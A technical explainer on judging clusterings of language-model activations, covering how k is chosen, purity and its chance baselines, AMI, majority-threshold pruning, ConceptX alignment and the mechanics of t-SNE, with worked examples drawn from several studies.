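In practice, k-means doesn't always find the best solution, and von Luxburg argues that this makes stability more useful for choosing k. When k is too large, different starting points tend to lead to different results, so instability can be a sign that k should be reduced. But she expects this to work only for roughly round, well-separated groups, and for around 10 of them rather than 100, so it would be little help in judging k = 500. Instability also rises with k on data without any groups, so researchers need a null baseline for comparison, such as the same data with the values in each dimension shuffled independently.

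Disagreement between seeds does not prove that groups are absent, either. In the high-dimensional cases that Lederman and colleagues studied, Lloyd's algorithm returns a different answer for almost every starting division, even though other methods can find the groups.

### A distance threshold in place of k

In Rumbelow's method, Exemplar Partitioning, the analyst chooses a distance threshold instead of the number of clusters. The method goes through a stream of activations and keeps some as reference points, called exemplars, each with its own region. An activation within the threshold of its nearest exemplar joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise, it becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, creates no new region.

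Exemplars stay fixed. When Rumbelow used running averages instead, they often produced huge regions that drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the stream. The method centres activations and scales them to unit length before comparing them. It sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances between sampled activations, so a 1st-percentile threshold admits only very close neighbours.

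The analyst still has to choose how fine the regions should be. Rumbelow tested different thresholds on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red". A coarse threshold gave three regions that matched the final colour perfectly (adjusted Rand index 1.00) but the ordered pair of colours only partly (0.57). A finer threshold gave seven regions, which scored 0.56 for the final colour and 0.99 for the pair. At 29 regions, both scores fell below 0.5. The activations are grouped both by final colour and by colour pair, and the threshold determines which grouping appears.

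The order of the stream also matters, because the first activation in an area becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow built regions from Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 with five streaming seeds at each of three thresholds, which gave about 300, 1,240 and 4,930 regions. She paired regions from different builds and measured the cosine between their means. To predict which regions would reappear, she ranked them by a score that combines the number of members with how closely the members' directions agree. The top fifth had average cosines of 0.80–0.83 and the bottom fifth 0.59–0.62.

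A researcher can compute this ranking from a single build and set the least reliable regions aside. The cosines themselves are harder to interpret because, when hundreds of regions cover the same space, even arbitrary regions will have fairly close counterparts in another build. Centring removes the inflation from a shared offset, but a matched cosine, unlike an ARI, is not corrected for these chance matches.

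Rumbelow also tested whether the regions correspond to recognisable concepts, using 500 concepts from the AxBench benchmark and activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. She represented each region by either its mean or its exemplar. For each concept, she used 144 labelled texts to choose the region that best detected it, then tested that region on 72 new texts. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one that doesn't (0.5 is chance).

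| Number of regions | AUROC, region mean | AUROC, exemplar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

Increasing the number of regions about eightyfold changes the score for means by less than 0.05, and the largest set does not score highest. Means beat exemplars at every size, so an average can be a good detector even if the model never produces that exact vector. The best score is close to the 0.946 of a probe trained on labelled activations, but a classifier that uses only word counts scores 0.931. High scores on this benchmark are therefore limited evidence that the regions capture more than vocabulary.

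Rumbelow also built regions from 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts and measured the share of harmful prompts that fell in regions with no benign ones. Before instruction tuning, the share was 2–23% across Gemma's layers and 23–53% in layers 10–14 of Llama-3.1-8B. A small region can contain only harmful prompts by chance, so she shuffled the labels while keeping the regions fixed. The shares fell to almost zero, so region size doesn't explain the result.

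After instruction tuning, the shares reached 99% in Gemma and 100% in Llama at the layers with the clearest separation. Shuffling labels cannot show whether the regions reflect harmfulness or just differences in wording between the prompt collections. To test this, Rumbelow ran k-means with 161 clusters on the words and word pairs in the prompts, and 27% of harmful prompts fell in purely harmful clusters. Wording alone could therefore account for the grouping in untuned Gemma, but not for the near-complete separation after tuning.

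## Majority labels, purity and the number of clusters

Researchers who name clusters after their majority labels often report purity, the share of all points that match their cluster's label. Purity tends to rise when clusters get smaller or when one class is much more common than the others, so a purity of 0.8 can be a strong result or no better than chance.

### How purity grows with k

For N points in clusters ω₁, …, ωₖ and classes c₁, …, c_J,

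purity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |ωᵢ ∩ cⱼ|

Purity is the fraction of all N items that carry their cluster's majority label. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives an example with 17 documents in three clusters. The majority labels cover 5, 4 and 3 documents, so purity is 12/17, or 0.71. The adjusted Rand index for the same clusters is only 0.24.

Splitting a cluster never lowers purity. If a cluster with majority label A splits in two, each part's majority label covers at least as many points as A does in that part, so the two parts together have at least as many points matching their cluster's label as the original cluster did. When every point has its own cluster, every point matches its cluster's label and purity is 1.

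Purity can fall as k increases, because k-means with a larger k doesn't simply split the clusters it found with a smaller k. If points are spread evenly along a line, with the lower half labelled A and the upper half B, purity is 1 with k = 2. With k = 3, k-means cuts the line at one third and two thirds, so the middle cluster is half A and half B, and purity drops to 0.83. Purity still tends to rise with k, because it must reach 1 once every point has its own cluster.

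Purity rises with the number of clusters even when the labels are unrelated to the points. Suppose 100 points are randomly labeled, 50 as A and 50 as B, and grouped into 50 pairs. The two points in a pair share a label about half the time. A matching pair adds 2 to the count of majority labels and a mixed pair adds 1, so expected purity is about 1.5/2 = 0.75. With 100 clusters of one point each, purity is 1. The table shows the expected purity for random labels and clusters of equal size.

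| Clusters | Points per cluster | 50 A, 50 B | 80 A, 20 B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Chance inflates purity most when clusters are small. Belinkov and Glass used 500 clusters, but the clusters averaged 215 frames each, so random labels would have given a purity only one or two percentage points above 7%, the share of frames labelled "s".

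Unequal class sizes affect purity at every k, because purity can never be lower than the share of the most common class. A clustering in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) shows how much of a score this can explain. It divided 2,048 features of the language model GPT-2 Small into ten groups. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature was labelled by the kind of token that accompanies it: symbolic (mostly punctuation), alphabetic, numeric or mixed.

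Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues' main method, which compares features by the tokens that occur together around strong activations, scored a purity of 0.760. Three other versions of the clustering all scored 0.754, although their clusters differed greatly from those of the main method. None of these versions had a cluster with an alphabetic majority, so probably every cluster was labeled "symbolic" and 75.4% of the features are symbolic. If so, putting all the features into one cluster would also score 0.754. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues advise caution about a difference as small as the main method's advantage, which amounts to about 12 features.

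### Correcting the score

The simplest correction is to keep the clusters, shuffle the labels among the points many times and compute purity after each shuffle. De Vries, Geva and Trotman (2012), in *Document Clustering Evaluation*, recommend subtracting such a random baseline from any measure of cluster quality. Clusters of one point then score 0, because their purity and their baseline are both 1. The baseline accounts for both small clusters and unequal classes.

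Shuffling the labels can set the baseline too low for speech, because one phone usually covers several successive frames. Those frames have similar activations and will often fall in the same cluster, even if the layer only tracks something that changes slowly, such as loudness. Shifting the whole label sequence along the recording by a few seconds gives a fairer baseline, because it preserves the runs of identical labels that shuffling breaks up.

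Adjusted mutual information (AMI) also corrects for chance. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of points in both cluster i and class j, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the sizes of that cluster and class. The mutual information between the clusters U and the classes V is

I(U, V) = Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ/N) log(N nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ bⱼ))

It measures how much knowing a point's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, which for the clusters is H(U) = −Σᵢ (aᵢ/N) log(aᵢ/N). Then

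AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H(U) + H(V)) − E[I])

where E[I] is the average of I over all random assignments that keep the sizes of the clusters and classes fixed. AMI averages 0 for random labels and is 1 when clusters and classes match exactly.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides I by the average entropy without subtracting E[I], so it doesn't solve the problem. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) compared 10,000 random clusterings at each k with a fixed set of classes. Average NMI rose with k, most clearly when there were few points per cluster, while the adjusted Rand index stayed near 0. They derived the exact formula for E[I] so that mutual information could also be adjusted to stay near 0 for random clusterings.

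*FastAMI* (2023) points out that AMI still favours larger numbers of clusters when researchers compare many clusterings with one fixed set of labels, so it is not a neutral way to choose k. A standardised version instead gives the number of standard deviations between the observed score and the score expected by chance. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) explains that the expected score depends on which random clusterings one averages over. AMI's usual model keeps cluster sizes fixed, but k-means can return different sizes on every run.

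A different correction reverses the question and asks how concentrated each class is in a single cluster. Malan, Slabbert and Kamper (2026), in *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery*, describe this as inverse purity, which is the purity formula with clusters and classes swapped:

inverse purity = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ |ωᵢ ∩ cⱼ|

Inverse purity falls when a class is scattered over many clusters. But putting everything in one cluster gives a perfect score of 1, so it is useful only alongside purity.

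Researchers can also score the labels on held-out points. They run k-means and choose the majority labels on one part of the data, assign the remaining points to their nearest centroids, and count how many have the predicted label. With random labels, accuracy is roughly the share of the most common class, however many clusters there are. The held-out points should come from different recordings or documents than the training points, since otherwise near-copies of them can be counted as new data.

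The next table compares these scores on 100 points, 50 from each class.

| Clusters | Purity | Shuffled-label baseline | Inverse purity | AMI | Held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, one per class | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 pairs, each from one class | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 50 random pairs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

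Every pair in the second row is perfectly pure, but AMI is only 0.18 because it also penalises splitting two classes into 50 clusters. A low AMI can therefore mean mixed clusters or too many clusters, and purity with its baseline is needed to tell which. In the 2017 speech study, which used 500 clusters for 60 phone labels, even perfectly pure clusters would have had an AMI below 1. Held-out accuracy, however, doesn't penalise splitting at all. With very many clusters, it is close to the accuracy of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known point.

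None of these scores measures whether the data has gaps. The evenly filled line with labels A and B has perfect purity, inverse purity and AMI at k = 2, and near-perfect held-out accuracy.

### What a majority label hides

Purity ignores how the rest of a cluster is made up, a weakness that Malan and colleagues also discuss. For example, one speech cluster might have 40% "s" frames and 39% "z" frames, while another has 40% "s" frames and the rest spread thinly over dozens of phones. Both get the name "s" and a purity of 0.40, but the first is a cluster of hissing sounds, and relabelling 1% of its frames could change its name to "z". Listing the top two or three labels with their shares takes little effort and shows the difference between the two clusters.

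Several clusters can also share one name. In the main clustering by Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, nine of the ten clusters are called "symbolic", but the share of symbolic features in them ranges from 49.1% to 92.7%. Two of the nine contain unusually many Python keywords, operators and brackets, so they might be clusters of code, which readers can't tell from the shared name.

When common classes take up several clusters, rare classes can end up as the majority label of none. Simons (2024), in *Meaning at the Planck Scale?*, clustered occurrences of the word "Planck" in physics papers, using activations from five BERT-type language models. The senses ranged from the Planck space mission, with 1,426 labelled occurrences, to Planck's constant and Planck's law, with 52 each. Simons set k to the number of senses and kept the best of 100 k-means runs. With six senses, the weaker models produced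 up to three clusters dominated by the space mission. With three such clusters, only three remain for the other five senses, so at least two of those senses are not the majority label of any cluster. Simons suggests that this happens partly because k-means tends to divide large groups.

A label may also merely correlate with whatever formed the cluster. Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, clustered text from the Pile, a large training collection drawn from sources such as Wikipedia and code. They measured purity by source for several kinds of text vector, averaging over 50 million clusters, and took the fairly high values as a sign that the vectors agree with human judgement about types of data. But one of the two kinds of vector with the highest purity is an average of the model's input token vectors,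 which ignores word order. Vocabulary is apparently enough to separate the sources, so a cluster named "Wikipedia" may be a cluster of texts with similar words.

To separate a label from a suspected cause, researchers need inputs that have one without the other. For example, Wikipedia articles about programming could show whether clusters follow source or vocabulary. Shuffling the labels cannot distinguish the two, as was also true of Rumbelow's harmful prompts.

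Sam and colleagues report no chance baseline for their purities. They also weight every cluster equally when averaging purity. This made little difference because they kept cluster sizes similar, but it can matter a lot when sizes differ. If nine clusters hold one point each and a tenth holds 91 points, about half of them from each of two classes, the average purity over clusters is 0.95, while the purity over all points is 0.55.

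### Rules for choosing k

Researchers often set k to the number of classes, as Simons did. This makes the clusters easy to compare with the labels, but it assumes that each class forms one cluster, which is part of what the analysis should test. Three common rules for choosing k use only the activations.

**The elbow rule** is to plot the k-means objective E against k and look for a bend after which extra clusters reduce E only slightly. In high dimensions there may be no visible bend. If points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, E falls roughly as k^(−2/d). Doubling k halves E in two dimensions but lowers it by only 1.4% in 100 dimensions, so the curve there is smooth and nearly flat.

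**The silhouette rule** picks the k with the highest average silhouette score. The score is undefined for k = 1, so the rule always reports at least two clusters, even for points spread evenly along a line. On high-dimensional activations, the scores are often close to zero at every k, so tiny differences determine which k the rule picks.

**The gap statistic** compares log E with its average on reference data without groups, usually points spread evenly over a box as wide as the data in each dimension. It picks the smallest k after which the difference stops growing by more than random variation. Unlike the silhouette rule, it can return k = 1. But activations rarely fill a box, and this can mislead the rule. Suppose the data are points spread evenly along the diagonal of a square. As k increases, log E falls by about 2 log k for the diagonal but by only log k for the filled square. The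 gap therefore keeps growing, and the rule keeps adding clusters even though the diagonal has no groups. Rotating the box to follow the diagonal solves the problem for a straight line but not for a curve.

De Vries and colleagues subtracted their random baseline from a measure based on E and found a clear best k that the uncorrected curve did not show. Such a peak is weak evidence of groups. Real and random clusters fit equally well when all points share one cluster (k = 1) and when each point has its own, so the difference between them must peak in between. Even for 100 evenly spaced points on a line, which have no groups, it peaks at about k = 14.

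Sometimes rules for choosing the number of clusters give different answers because there is no single right number. In Rumbelow's colour experiment, for example, coarse and fine regions each matched a different real pattern.

Plotting scores over many values of k avoids having to pick one in advance. Malan and colleagues tested three systems that find and cluster word-like pieces of speech, with six values of k from 500 to 20,000. They adapted their scores to pieces that don't line up with word boundaries. As k rose, clusters became more consistent, but words became more scattered across clusters. The best combined score came from one system at k = 3,000. The recordings contain 8,372 distinct word pronunciations, so setting k to the number of classes would have missed this score.

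For hidden activations, a curve over k should show purity, its shuffled-label baseline and AMI together. If one layer scores higher than another at k = 100, 500 and 2,000, the choice of k probably doesn't explain the difference. If the order changes with k, the layers may differ in how finely they divide the classes. A curve can also show that k hardly matters, as with Rumbelow's concept-detection scores.

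### 106 languages in 18 or 35 clusters

In *Deep Language Geometry*, Shamrai and Hamolia (2025) report high purity with little sign of separate groups. They represented each of 106 languages by a vector with a 1 for each language-model weight whose importance score for text in that language is above the median, and a 0 for every other weight. The scores are computed partly from hidden activations, but the vectors are not themselves activations. The distance between two languages is the number of positions where their vectors differ, averaged over three models and three text collections. They converted these distances into points in 104 dimensions and ran k-means, setting k to the number of language families and then to the number of branches within them.

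| Labels | k | Languages per cluster | Purity | ARI | Silhouette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Families | 18 | 5.9 | 0.755 | 0.116 | 0.047 |
| Branches | 35 | 3.0 | 0.811 | 0.434 | 0.056 |

The purity for families is less impressive because about 60 of the 106 languages are Indo-European. Putting every language in one cluster would score about 0.57, and random groups of six would score slightly more. For branches, random groups of three would score only about 0.4, so 0.811 is a much stronger result. The random baselines assume clusters of equal size. They would be higher if k-means returned many single-language clusters, since each of those is perfectly pure. The clusters are also so small that moving one language can change a cluster's purity by a third.

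The adjusted Rand index (ARI) for families is low at least partly because the clustering splits them. With 18 clusters of about six languages each, the Indo-European family must be spread across many clusters, and the ARI counts every separated pair of languages as a disagreement. Branches are smaller, so fewer of their pairs are separated. Shamrai and Hamolia conclude that the vectors capture finer groups of languages better than broad families, and the comparison with chance supports this conclusion.

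Neither purity value shows gaps between the groups. Shamrai and Hamolia read the silhouette scores of about 0.05 as a sign that many languages lie almost as close to another cluster as to their own. But low scores are hard to interpret in 104 dimensions, because two round groups with centres nearly five standard deviations apart would also score about 0.05, and the paper doesn't include a null baseline.

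Shamrai and Hamolia also tried HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense regions and does not need k in advance. With a minimum cluster size of two, it found 24 clusters and left out Crimean Tatar as an outlier. In the k-means result with 18 clusters, Turkish is grouped with Hungarian and Finnish instead of with the other Turkic languages. If the majority label there is Uralic, the family of Hungarian and Finnish, purity counts Turkish as one error, and the cluster's name does not show that the cluster contains Turkish.

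## Discarding clusters below a majority threshold

A cluster named "s" may contain only 8% "s" frames. When a plot has hundreds of such clusters, most of its labels are misleading and the good ones are hard to spot. Researchers therefore often set a pruning threshold and drop every cluster whose majority label has a smaller share. Belinkov and Glass used a threshold of 10–20% and found groups easier to see at every layer. But this rule drops clusters for having mixed labels, so the remaining ones will look less mixed whether or not the activations separate the classes.

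### Purity and gaps that pruning creates

Discarding clusters below a majority threshold can produce perfect purity even when labels are random. In the earlier example of 50 random pairs, the expected purity is about 0.75. A threshold of 60% removes every mixed pair and leaves about 25 pairs with a purity of exactly 1.

Pruning can also create a gap where the activations have none. Suppose 1,000 points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and each point has label B with probability equal to its position and label A otherwise. The labels then change smoothly from almost all A near 0 to almost all B near 1. K-means with k = 10 cuts the line into ten equal pieces, with expected majority shares that fall from 95% at the ends to 55% in the middle.

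| Pruning threshold | Points remaining | Purity of the rest | Emptied stretch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0.75 | None |
| 60% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

With an 80% majority threshold, a plot of the remaining centroids would show two groups far apart, because the discarded centroids are the ones that would have shown that A changes gradually into B.

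Pruning tends to reduce the number of different labels, which makes neighbouring centroids' labels match more often by chance, even though pruning does not by itself move centroids with the same label closer together. Two random centroids match 1.7% of the time with 60 equally common labels, and 10% of the time with ten.

Pruning clusters by a rule that ignores labels avoids most of this problem. Harwath and Glass pruned by variance, so nothing guaranteed that purity would rise when they tightened the limit. The rise they found is therefore evidence that compact clusters tend to be purer. Labels still had some influence, because Harwath and Glass chose variance after noticing that it predicted purity, but they did not use labels to decide whether to keep each cluster. One of their 50 most compact clusters had a purity of only 0.08, and a 10% majority threshold would have hidden this failure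 by discarding the cluster.

### What disappears first

Coverage is the share of points, clusters or classes that remains after pruning, and these three shares can differ widely. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, ran k-means with k = 350 on activations from CodeBERT, a language model for program code. They counted a cluster as labelled if enough of its tokens shared a syntactic tag, and a tag as covered if at least one cluster matched it. The table shows their results for the original model and for a version further trained to recognise programming languages.

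| Model | Threshold | Clusters labelled | Tags covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85% | 332 of 350 | 50.0% |
| Original | 90% | 328 of 350 | 50.0% |
| Original | 95% | 314 of 350 | 50.0% |
| Further trained | 85% | 308 of 350 | 12.7% |
| Further trained | 90% | 295 of 350 | 12.7% |
| Further trained | 95% | 273 of 350 | 12.7% |

In the original model, about nine in ten clusters meet the majority threshold, but half of the tags have no cluster of their own. Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% discards 18 more clusters, but every tag that had a cluster at 85% still has one. The two models' tag percentages are not directly comparable because the second model's set includes tags from six programming languages.

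Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, found a similar imbalance in a version of the language model BERT trained to assign detailed grammatical tags. With k-means and a 95% threshold, 70.5% of clusters matched a tag, but those clusters covered only 23.6% of the tags. Hawasly and colleagues report both figures and their average, 0.47, which alone would not show the difference.

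Rare classes tend to disappear first because they seldom make up a large share of any cluster. Suppose a phone had 22 frames in the development set that Belinkov and Glass clustered. Even if k-means put all 22 in one cluster of average size, they would make up just over 10% of it, so the phone would barely pass a 10% threshold and would fail an 11% one.

K-means makes this worse by favouring clusters of similar size. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) describes this tendency as a poor fit to real language, where a few words are very common and most are rare. In tests on three languages, methods that build clusters by joining similar items recovered distinct words better than k-means did.

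A fairly common class can also end up with no cluster named after it if its points are spread across many clusters. For example, a phone that makes up 5% of every cluster cannot reach a 10% threshold. Its frames may stay in the analysis, but only in clusters named after other phones.

At k = 500, Harwath and Glass's stricter variance limit kept 56% of the clusters but 81% of the distinct labels. They use "coverage" in another sense, to mean the share of a word's occurrences that its cluster captures. Tightening the limit removed 43% of the segments but raised average coverage in this sense from 0.332 to 0.375.

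### How often chance passes the threshold

Belinkov and Glass did not estimate how many clusters would pass their threshold by chance. The estimate below uses their published counts and assumes that clusters are unrelated to phones and each contain 107,620 / 500 ≈ 215 frames. It counts only clusters that pass as "s", the most common phone, which accounts for 7.25% of frames.

If frames are independent, the number of "s" frames in a cluster follows a binomial distribution. The chance of at least m such frames among n is

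P(X ≥ m) = Σⱼ₌ₘⁿ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where p = 0.0725 and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames from n. A cluster of 215 frames needs 22 "s" frames to reach 10% and 43 to reach 20%. On average it has 15.6.

Neighbouring frames are not independent, because they overlap and usually belong to the same phone. If k-means assigns frames in runs of five from the same phone, a cluster of 215 frames contains only 43 independent draws. The run length of five is illustrative, because Belinkov and Glass give no phone durations.

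| Frames in cluster | Independent draws | Passes 10% as "s" | Passes 20% as "s" | Threshold for under 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 215 | 215 | 6.5% | About 1 in a billion | 12% |
| 215 | 43 | 20% | 0.3% | 19% |
| 50 | 50 | 30% | 0.3% | 17% |
| 50 | 10 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

The last column gives the lowest whole-number threshold that fewer than 1% of random clusters would pass as "s". For clusters of average size, it is 12% with independent frames and 19% with runs of five. At 10%, the low end of the range in the 2017 study, about 33 of the 500 clusters would pass by chance with independent frames, and about 100 with runs of five. At 20%, the high end, one or two would pass with runs of five.

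These figures are lower than the chance that a cluster passes under some phone's label, because other phones can also reach the threshold. If five other phones each covered 5% of frames, the 20% in the second row would rise to roughly 40%. With only ten draws, some phone always covers at least a tenth of the cluster, so every cluster passes a 10% threshold. At least 55% of clusters would pass a 20% threshold, which requires only two draws with the same label.

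Chance is a much weaker explanation for clusters named after rarer phones. With 43 draws, a phone that covers 1% of frames makes up at least 10% of a random cluster about once in 14,000 times, compared with once in five for "s". The odds differ this much because a 10% share is ten times the rarer phone's overall rate but only 1.4 times that of "s". A single threshold is therefore too lenient for common phones and needlessly strict for rare ones. If a pruned plot has dots for many rare phones, those dots are probably not due to chance.

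### ConceptX and the 90% rule

Studies of language models often use much higher thresholds. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConceptX, a method that matches clusters of activations with human-defined categories such as parts of speech, meanings, word endings and short strings of letters. A cluster counts as aligned with a category if at least 90% of its members belong to that category.

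ConceptX uses Ward clustering instead of k-means. Ward clustering starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that increase within-cluster variance the least. Sajjad and colleagues applied it to 25,000 different words with ten occurrences each. They stopped at 1,000 clusters because the usual rules for choosing the number were unreliable. The elbow curve had no bend, and the silhouette score was best at just ten clusters.

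Across seven models, the share of aligned clusters, averaged over layers, ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R. These figures depend on how the 90% threshold is calculated. The printed formula divides the number of shared words by J, the number of words in the human-defined category, so a cluster would have to contain 90% of all the adjectives in the data to match "adjective". But in an appendix example, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective" because over 90% of its words are adjectives, which requires dividing by the size of the cluster. The printed denominator is probably a mistake, since hardly any of 1,000 clusters could hold 90% of a large category.

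The same example shows that a 90% threshold can be easy to pass. If half of all words were nouns, a cluster of two random words would contain only nouns 25% of the time. Sajjad and colleagues warn that very small clusters give "high but wrong alignment scores", which is one reason they did not use more clusters. A cluster also has many chances to pass because it needs to match only one category from a long list, which includes 1,272 detailed grammatical tags.

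Some matches provide little information about grammar or meaning. XLM-R and the other multilingual model had the highest alignment, and matches with strings of letters were especially common in both. Sajjad and colleagues attribute these matches to multilingual models splitting words into many small pieces. A ranking of models by total alignment therefore partly reflects how they split words.

*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on models trained further for particular tasks, raised the threshold to 95% and required more than five different words. The word minimum reduces chance matches more than the higher threshold does, since six random words in the example above would all be nouns only 1.6% of the time. The paper's formula divides by the size of the first group in each comparison, which gives the intended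 share when that group is the cluster.

Durrani and colleagues state in a footnote, without giving figures, that their patterns were consistent at lower and higher thresholds. The claim is plausible for their largest differences. At most 23% of clusters in any layer of the original BERT matched a part of speech, compared with close to 84% after training on parts of speech. A moderate change in threshold is unlikely to reverse that difference, but it could change the percentages or reorder models with similar scores.

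### Clusters that fail without being noise

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used a 90% rule before ConceptX did, and also asked people to judge the clusters. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer matched a part of speech, but annotators found 243 of a random sample of 279 meaningful (87%). People can find a connection in many lists of words, so the 87% would be more convincing if annotators had also rated random lists. Even so, a large share of the failures to match came from the labels. Merging the parts of speech into nine broader groups raised the matches from 30% to 50% with the clusters unchanged.

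Clusters that fail a majority threshold often combine related categories. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) describes a cluster containing both "Sweden" and "Swedish", which mixes proper nouns and adjectives but is clearly about countries. Discarding it as noise would remove a sensible group because the chosen labels separate its members. In speech, a cluster split evenly between "s" and "z" could fail a 60% threshold for the same reason.

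### Pruning for display

Pruning still makes a crowded plot easier to read. Labelling a dot "s" when only 8% of the cluster's frames are "s" misleads readers, and removing the label corrects this. Removing the dot as well is riskier. Researchers can instead run t-SNE on all the centroids and show those below the threshold in grey, so readers can see where the mixed clusters lie.

Researchers should set the threshold from a null baseline rather than from how the plot looks. They can shuffle the labels, or shift them for speech, and measure how large a majority share arises by chance. For each cluster size, they can then choose a threshold that, for example, only 1% of shuffled clusters reach. A separate threshold for each label would also correct for common classes reaching high shares by chance more often.

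Readers also need to know how much the plot leaves out. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports coverage for a method that groups language-model activations by density and discards isolated points as noise. Median coverage was 0.447, so the clusters typically contained less than half of the tokens. Researchers who apply a majority threshold should report the shares of points, clusters and classes that remain, and list the classes that disappear.

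A single threshold can also make one layer look better by accident. Belinkov and Glass adjusted theirs according to how much data would remain, so differences between their pruned plots may come partly from the threshold as well as the activations. Using the same series of thresholds at every layer, such as 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, would separate these effects. If one layer has both higher purity and higher coverage at every threshold, the threshold does not explain its advantage. If it has higher purity but lower coverage, pruning may only have removed more of its difficult frames.

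## How t-SNE turns distances into a picture

Pruning affects which dots appear in a plot, and t-SNE determines their positions. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the algorithm, which converts the distances between activations into weights for how strongly each point is treated as a neighbour of every other point. The algorithm then moves dots around the plane until weights computed from the dots resemble those computed from the activations, so the plot isn't a scaled-down copy of the original distances.

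### From distances to neighbour weights

The weight that activation xᵢ gives to activation xⱼ is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The numerator is the height of a Gaussian curve centred on xᵢ with width σᵢ. The denominator makes the weights given by each point sum to 1.

Suppose four points A, B, C and D lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 5. With σ = 1, the numerators for A are e^−0.5 = 0.607 for B, e^−2 = 0.135 for C and e^−12.5 = 0.000004 for D. They sum to 0.742, so A gives B a weight of 0.607/0.742 = 0.82. The table shows the weights A and D give the other points at two values of σ.

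| Weights given by | σ | to A | to B | to C | to D | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | – | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.000 | 1.6 |
| A | 3 | – | 0.474 | 0.401 | 0.125 | 2.7 |
| D | 1 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.970 | – | 1.1 |
| D | 3 | 0.197 | 0.324 | 0.479 | – | 2.8 |

A gives D almost no weight at the smaller width and an eighth of its total weight at the larger one. The weights are also relative. Each point's weights must sum to 1, so even an isolated point has "near" neighbours. At σ = 1, D gives 97% of its weight to its nearest neighbour, which is 3 away. That is more than A gives to B at a distance of 1.

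The user doesn't choose σ directly but sets the perplexity, which is

exp(−Σⱼ p(j|i) ln p(j|i))

If a point gives equal weight to 30 others and none to the rest, its perplexity is 30. For each point, the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives it the same perplexity as every other point, so points in sparse regions get wider curves. In the example, D needs a σ of about 1.4 to match the perplexity that A has at σ = 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggest a perplexity between 5 and 50, though a sensible value also depends on the number of points.

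The weights of a pair can differ a lot in the two directions. With σ = 1 everywhere, D gives C 0.970 but C gives D only 0.015. For n points, t-SNE combines the two directions into one affinity:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

This comes to 0.123 for C and D, about three quarters of the 0.165 for A and B, although C and D are three times as far apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton average the two directions because an outlier could otherwise have tiny affinities with every other point, and its position in the plot would then hardly affect the result.

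### Why the plane gets a heavier tail

For dots yᵢ and yⱼ in the plane, t-SNE uses a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z, where wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Z is the sum of w over all ordered pairs, so the q values sum to 1, as the p values do. The curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". Its heavy tail falls much more slowly with distance than a Gaussian's.

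The heavy tail is meant to address the crowding problem, in which a plane has too little room for points at moderate distances. If points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, doubling the radius multiplies the number of points inside by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a plane, doubling the radius multiplies the area by only 4, so a plot that gave every point the same amount of space would have to stretch the doubled radius to 32 times the original. A plane also can't preserve as many equal distances, since eleven points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions but only three can in a plane.

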